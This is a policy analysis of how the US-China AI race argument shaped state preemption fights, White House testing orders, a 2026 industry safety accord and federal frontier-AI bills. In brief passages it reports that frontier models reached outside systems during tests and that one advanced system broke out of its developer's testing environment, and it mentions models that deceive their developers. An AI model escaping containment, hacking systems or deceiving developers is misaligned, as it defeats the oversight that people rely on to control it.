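Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. This is a good answer for large companies such as Google, but it is weaker for a company with ten employees. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed the state laws and concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos had not arrived. Colorado was the only state to have placed extensive duties on developers. They did agree with supporters of preemption that building general-purpose models is a national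 industry and the part of AI where federal rules make most sense.

A patchwork of state laws does impose costs, but they only weakly support the race argument, because they fall hardest on small companies, while the American lead in frontier models depends on a few very large ones. R Street might answer that the race is also about how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, where small companies matter more. For frontier developers, though, the state laws passed so far are similar. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that meets New York's shorter deadline will usually satisfy California too. If the differences became expensive, Congress could remove them by making the strictest state's rules national. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that centralizing regulation can even increase the burden, as critics say happened with nuclear power and drugs.

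### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language and that Scalise hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order with the same aim leaked around the same time. Sanders and Schneier write that an outpouring of opposition, including from some Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks. Congress did not adopt the ban, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

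*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China, and argues that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Its other two complaints about state laws are that some force "ideological bias" into models and that some regulate conduct in other states. The only law it singles out is Colorado's, which sought to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

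An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one tells federal agencies to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to broadband money left over after networks have been built, as far as federal law allows.
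- Other agencies must consider making their grants depend on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

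The disclosure standard could matter most for frontier developers, because laws like SB 53 mostly require them to publish and report information. It is also the only item on the list that might replace a state duty with a federal one.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and a state government's own use of AI resemble the concessions that Cruz offered Blackburn, but they apply only to the legislation that White House advisers were told to draft. The order does not exempt child-safety laws from the task force or from the Commerce Department's list.

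### The legislative framework of March 2026

That draft came out on 20 March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short set of recommendations to Congress. It proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. They could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, and decide where data centers go. The White House said in the accompanying release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), that a patchwork of state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race".

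If Congress adopted these recommendations, it would probably override the main duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The framework asks Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, and on frontier models it asks only that security agencies have the skills to understand the risks and make plans for them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the administration would apparently prefer Congress to bar states from regulating developers and not regulate them itself. The framework is narrower than the House moratorium and proposes some federal protections for children, but like the moratorium, it offers little to replace state rules on frontier safety.

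The framework's national security argument could equally support strong federal rules. If a model's dangers are too serious to leave to California, the federal government has a reason to deal with them.

### Lawsuits and the states' response

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case two weeks later. This appears to have been the government's first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. A senior official invoked "America's success in the AI race" in the Justice Department's announcement (2026), but the legal claim had nothing to do with China. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups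 while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

No court ruled on this. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers and, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but Polis had criticized the original law from the day he signed it, and legislators had delayed it once. In July the FTC proposed a policy under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the proposal mentioned, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

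Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling does little to settle whether such laws are constitutional. xAI appealed. Neither this law nor Colorado's addressed the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

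Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed its audit requirement the following month. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The leading House bill, which combines preemption with federal duties, was being rewritten so that stricter state rules would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

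## The White House order on testing frontier models, and the 2026 calls for a slowdown

While the Trump administration was fighting state AI laws, some of its own officials wanted the federal government to test frontier models before release. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order to set up this testing, saying it could get in the way of the American lead over China. The race argument has not been used so clearly against any other measure on frontier models. But the testing was voluntary, so the order would not have bound developers, and Trump signed a very similar one twelve days later.

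### Mythos and the case for early testing

The officials were worried about cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*). Attackers can use such a model to break into systems, but defenders can also use it to find and fix flaws in their own. If government agencies, banks and hospitals get it some weeks before everyone else, they can patch the worst flaws first.

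That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Some of Trump's allies then proposed better ways of getting such tools to trusted security experts (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

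The government already had a modest testing program. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early versions of their models so it could assess the models' capabilities and security before release (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). No law required this. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the planned order as largely an extension of CAISI's agreements, with more coordination between agencies.

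### The canceled signing

Most of the draft order, which leaked to the press, directed federal agencies to improve their own cyber defenses. One section directed them to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", outside organizations that would get it before the public.

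OpenAI supported the draft's general outline, while other industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14 (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's lead AI adviser, helped review the draft that week, and officials expected him to support it. But he began raising objections on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one White House official. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington.

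Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him at greater length. He then talked about the jobs that AI was creating and ended, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

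Sacks had made much the same argument to Trump, according to Cai and colleagues' sources. He said that government review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also said that companies were already cooperating, which makes it harder to see how the order would threaten the US lead. Inviting companies to do what they already do would not slow them much, and a company that found 90 days too long could offer fewer days or none.

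The race argument against the draft therefore relied heavily on another of Sacks's worries, that the voluntary system would one day become mandatory. He had some grounds for this prediction. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. But the drafters had anticipated the worry and written that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

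Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but granted that a 90-day review would be a real drawback in a fast-moving race. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. CAISI might have struggled to keep up. But delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay research on its successor.

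### What changed in the signed order

Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the earlier version in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences, the length of the review and a small change to the Commerce Department's role.

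| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Text says the section does not authorize it | Same text |
| Decision on which models count as covered | National Security Agency (NSA), using classified tests | Same |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
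| Sharing of software flaws and patches | Voluntary clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Same |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. But the order sets no minimum for either period and no penalty for a developer that doesn't participate.

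Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the bar on licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But Lennett found the bar in the May draft, as did Frazier and Rozenshtein, so it cannot have been a concession that Trump won by postponing the order. Perhaps Sacks and Baasch had secured it earlier, or had to defend it in the final talks. Axios also reports that some people involved wanted mandatory testing and that Sacks kept the framework voluntary.

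Some opponents of government involvement were unhappy with the result. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, called the shorter review a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks "lost the war" because Trump had signed practically the same document. Adam Thierer of R Street complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use the order to gain control over AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, by contrast, said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

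The White House denied that it was overseeing models at all. It said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, in a post quoted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). Agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not judge how much the reviews would slow developers down.

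### Other reasons for the postponement

Trump gave China as the reason for the delay, and the adviser who changed his mind had just made the same argument to him. This is better evidence of the argument's influence than the letters against California's SB 1047, because Newsom never mentioned China when he vetoed that bill. Still, China was as strong a competitor on 2 June, when Trump signed the second version, as it had been on 21 May, so he presumably did not think that all government review endangered the US lead. He mainly gained a shorter review by waiting, which part of the industry had been requesting before the ceremony was canceled.

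Industry pressure may explain Trump's decision to back off the order as much as the China race argument does. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes much of the decision to lobbying by Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk had also called Trump. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, Musk and Meta denied these accounts, saying that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to the president only after he had decided. Sacks's call is much better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

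The administration was also divided. Bessent reportedly led or belonged to a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the order. In *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026), Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, blamed such divisions for the "whiplash" over the order. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Several chief executives could not attend the signing at such short notice, and four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason for the delay.

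Because there were so many causes, the race argument can be credited with a twelve-day delay and perhaps with part of the cut from 90 days to 30. It may have done more to discourage mandatory testing, but Axios does not report which arguments Sacks used to keep the framework voluntary.

### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the AI industry should slow its development to give safety measures time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland, he replied that the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

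Trump did not rule out regulation, saying "We can put guardrails," but he did not describe any. He blamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said would not happen. Later that day he denied playing down the risks and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

He also suggested that winning would help manage the technology's risks. If so, the fifth premise of the race argument would be easy to defend, since a rule that lost America the lead would make people less safe. But that defense depends on the dominance doctrine's assumption that the winner stays in control. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over fears about AI, said in television interviews the same day that companies were building minds they did not understand. Coxon wanted the United States and China to slow down together.

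Sacks answered the executives differently, writing in a post quoted by Superville and Tang that they were setting the pace, so if they did not want superintelligence they could "agree not to build it". This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls for restraint while building ever more capable models. However, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, and a promise to slow down together is hard to enforce. The race argument describes the same problem between countries. A federal law could solve it among American developers by binding them all at once, which would leave China as the main competitive objection.

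In May, Trump's worry about China and the wishes of much of the industry favored the same decision, so it is hard to tell which influenced him. In September, the heads of three leading developers asked for restraint, but he still invoked China. The China argument therefore probably appeals to him for reasons other than lobbying by those companies. His response also means that frontier developers cannot remove the obstacle simply by dropping their own objections.

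The exchange is weaker evidence about binding rules. The executives were calling for a slower pace, and Trump had no particular bill to accept or reject. A slowdown is also much more demanding than California's SB 53, so someone could oppose a slowdown because of China and still accept published safety plans or audits. Trump also had economic reasons to resist. His administration was counting on AI to help expand the economy, and in May he had cited jobs as well as China.

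The political claim is about legislatures, so neither episode tests it directly. Michigan Public notes that Congress would have to pass any binding rules on frontier models. One phone call may be enough to stop an executive order, but a bill's opponents have to persuade many lawmakers, and Cruz's warnings about China had not kept Republican senators united in 2025.

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the executives much as Trump did. He wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would be "a national security threat". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, cited the executives' statements as a reason for Congress to act immediately to slow development. Neither proposed specific measures. Superville and Tang add that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had failed in Congress for years, so fear of China is only one possible reason for inaction.

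### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had chosen to replace "artificial intelligence" in government. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

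- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

None of these commits a company to develop models more slowly. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It does say that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super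 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since set deadlines. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In early December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors, form their internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a first review by the board committee.

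The promise to hire auditors goes beyond what California requires, and it comes a year before the first audits under Illinois's law. The administration and the companies evidently think that the United States can stay ahead of China with outside audits in place. This makes it harder to argue that an audit requirement in state or federal law would by itself make the country lose the race. A legal requirement could still be more burdensome than the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines faces no legal penalty.

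## Federal safety bills presented as ways to beat China

The September accord gave frontier developers no legal duties. Some members of Congress want to create them, and since 2024 they have tried to use the race argument to support binding safety rules, presenting the rules as part of staying ahead of America's rivals. Bipartisan groups have written several such proposals, but Congress has passed none.

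Sponsors usually claim only that the United States would keep its lead under their rules. They dispute the premise that a rule would slow developers noticeably. China's record gives them some support. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, argues that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This doesn't show that regulation helped them, but it counts against the view that binding rules must cripple an industry. A few people go further and argue that safety rules would improve the United States' position against China.

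### How safety rules could help the United States stay ahead

One argument that safety laws would help the United States beat China is that people use AI more if they trust it. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2025) argued that China can order its people to adopt AI while the United States has to persuade them. Dorsey cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm, and another survey in which 81% of respondents said laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. Only about 10% of American businesses had adopted it. Dorsey concluded that China "will beat us if no one uses U.S. technology," not because it has less oversight.

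Heritage published this five days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so conservatives who worried about China did not all want the same policy. Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards before overriding conflicting state laws. One weakness in the argument is that people who tell a pollster a law would make them trust AI may not use it more once the law passes. The argument also supports some rules better than others. Most of the harms Dorsey describes involve chatbots and children, and a duty to report stolen model weights would probably do little to persuade an accountant to use AI at work.

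That duty is much easier to defend on security grounds. A single theft of weights could erase much of a lead, so a rule that made theft less likely could slow developers somewhat and still leave the United States further ahead. Rivals can also benefit from American models without stealing them. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that foreign actors, including some based in China, had used its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons development.

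Supporters of testing can also argue that it would prevent a disaster that might halt American AI development. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, the public might demand restrictions far harsher than a few weeks of tests. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to a press release on Capitol Releases. This argument holds only if the tests catch the danger and the backlash would hold back American developers more than Chinese ones.

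The boldest version of this argument is that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. Chinese developers rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes this reliance to China's limited computing power, estimated at a tenth of America's.

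The water skier analogy is useful, but it assumes that Chinese developers lose as much time as American ones. Suppose again that American developers are L months ahead and a rule delays them by d months. If Chinese developers are delayed by kd months as a result, the lead becomes L − (1 − k)d. For a water skier k is 1, so the lead stays the same however much the boat slows down. If k were 0.5, a two-month delay would cut a nine-month lead to eight months. Copying therefore limits how much of its lead the United States loses in a slowdown, but the lead grows only if k is more than 1.

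That might happen if a rule delayed the release of models but not the research behind them, because Chinese developers can only distill from models they can access. They would have less need to distill if China got more computing power. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post, identifies limits on publishing AI research and sharing model weights as rules that would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Those limits would most burden open-source developers, whose complaints strongly influenced the fight over California's SB 1047.

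In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If he is right, beating China is a poor reason either to reject such rules or to pass them.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced this bill on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than three months earlier. Despite its title, the bill would have given the federal government more control over releases than any of the later state laws gave state governments.

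The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have had to run a test the office designed and submit the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have banned its release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

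Other parts of the bill targeted foreign rivals more directly. They would have required developers to meet federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights, cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to verify the identity of foreign customers, and owners of the largest data centers to report the centers' locations.

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors said they wanted the American industry to remain "dominant over our foreign adversaries". Neither the announcement nor the bill names China. The sponsors also promised a "presumption of approval", a phrase that isn't in the bill, though the bill lets the reviewing office skip a review and bans a model only if that office objects. It is unclear from the bill whether a developer would have to wait for the office's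 answer, which greatly affects how long the rule could delay a model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* described the same bill as a way to reduce existential risks, though for another audience it was evidently about dominance. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told its readers that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization.

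The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and died when that Congress ended two weeks later. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. Romney, who was retiring, had called it "a starting point for discussion". The bill had so little time that we can learn almost nothing from its failure about whether the framing could work.

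### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them both times.

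| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger developers |
| Outside checks | Government review of the developer's own tests | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the biggest developers |
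| Incident reports | Not required | To federal and state regulators | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Power to stop a model | Government can ban its release | Courts can issue injunctions | Government can restrict its development, release or internal use |
| Largest fines | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
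| State laws | No preemption clause | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |

The June draft would have applied the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would also have raised the budget of CAISI, the government's testing body, from $15 million to $100 million a year. In return, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how the models were used. California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

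Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would work "without smothering American innovation", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the preemption a "generational mistake". Industry and labor groups also objected to the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal think tank, thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but did not want Congress to pass it as written.

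The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor checks each year that it has done so.
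- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough, which an audit of compliance does not.

If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary can suspend work on it or restrict its use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary again finds that the danger is present. The developer can challenge the order in court. State attorneys general can choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the disclosure, audit and verification rules.

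Unlike California's SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to report unauthorized access to a model's weights within 72 hours even if nobody has been hurt. That duty would fit the case for beating China particularly well, yet none of the six sponsors mentioned theft or China in the announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

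Most of them said the bill would leave the industry free to innovate. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest to saying it would help the country win. She said innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

The rewrite under way in late November would let stricter state rules survive, which would remove much of what preemption offered the industry. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

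### Whether the framing wins votes

The sponsors of these bills include conservative Republicans, which is some evidence that talk of American leadership makes it easier for the right to support safety rules. But those members may have already supported the rules and chosen the language afterwards. Houchin also had a more immediate reason, pointing out that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

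Support for the House proposal changed most clearly after its contents changed. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, gave similar reasons for a change of view in an endorsement published on Capitol Releases. The sponsors had talked about American leadership both times, so this argument cannot explain why these supporters changed their positions.

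In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the bill's remaining preemption and to its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but a company can break its own safety framework without causing an incident.

Dorsey's polls cannot show whether the framing persuades people, because their questions were about trust and regulation in general. A better test would describe the same bill to two randomly chosen groups, to one as protection against disaster and to the other as a way to beat China, and compare support for it. Even a large difference might not hold in Congress, where members also hear from companies, governors and party leaders.

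### What the framing could cost

Presenting safety as national security can leave some dangers out. Romney's bill barred the new office from requiring tests for anything except weapons and cyber risks. It would have covered a model that escaped its developer's control only so far as the model posed one of those risks, and it did not cover discrimination or lost jobs. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also talk about American leadership, but their bill has a broader list that includes loss of control and models that deceive their developers. It too leaves everyday harms to other laws.

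A more serious problem is that defending safety rules this way means accepting much of the race argument. Someone who defends audits because they help America win has agreed that winning matters greatly and that the lead is at risk. If an opponent shows that audits slow American developers more than Chinese ones, this defense fails, even if audits prevent serious accidents. Romney's bill was open to this reply because it called for the government to address extreme risks while ensuring that the industry could "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries".

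The same idea could influence decisions about particular models under the FRONTIER Act. Its verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. The definition does not specify whether a lead over China counts as a benefit. If it does, a verifier who believes that coming second would be disastrous could approve almost any American model. Commerce Department rules could prevent this by listing which benefits count.

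The framing may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A state newspaper has its own reasons to publish that view, but bills with "American dominance" in the title make it easier to believe. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls for both countries to treat safety as a shared priority instead. Hyams is on the board of a political action committee that supports AI safeguards.

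Supporters of regulation can also answer the race argument without promising to win the race. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that nobody tells the United States to repeal its clean air laws until China adopts them, because cleaner air benefits Americans whatever China does. On this view, a rule that makes American models safer can be worth passing even if it does not speed up American AI. AI differs from air pollution in that falling behind could itself be dangerous, so the rule's benefits at home still have to outweigh that risk.

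## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 US elections

The sponsors of these bills promise to keep America ahead, but polls suggest that most voters would not object to the bills without that promise. When pollsters make Americans choose between safety rules and faster AI development, large majorities usually choose the rules, and mentioning China changes fewer minds than supporters of the race argument might expect. Lawmakers who reject binding rules because of China would therefore not simply be following their voters.

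### Polls that put the trade-off directly

Gallup ran one such poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News named China in its poll question (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling firm Change Research went further and asked voters whether they would accept losing the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Politico asked about slowing down in another poll (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

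| Poll | Respondents | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Fox News, from Balara | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
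| Change Research, from Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, from Goddard | Americans, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

The Gallup and Fox News results are the most lopsided, but neither poll presented respondents with much of a trade-off. Gallup mentioned slower development but not China, and asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones. Fox News mentioned no downside to being careful, so someone who thinks the United States can be careful and still win could choose that option.

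Change Research's question comes closest to the race argument because it includes the risk that rules might make America lose its lead. Even so, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm found a similar result in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive. Most respondents to that survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

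Politico's poll is the main evidence on the other side. In it, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. People may be willing to risk the lead for safety rules but reluctant to slow down on purpose.

In an earlier survey, the polling group America's New Majority Project tested the China argument by asking the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. That is a large shift for one argument, but 50% still wanted limits.

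### Why the wording matters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the AP-NORC polling center, reported that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The same poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. General polls usually let people call everything important, so these answers show which worries are more widespread, but not what anyone would give up to address them.

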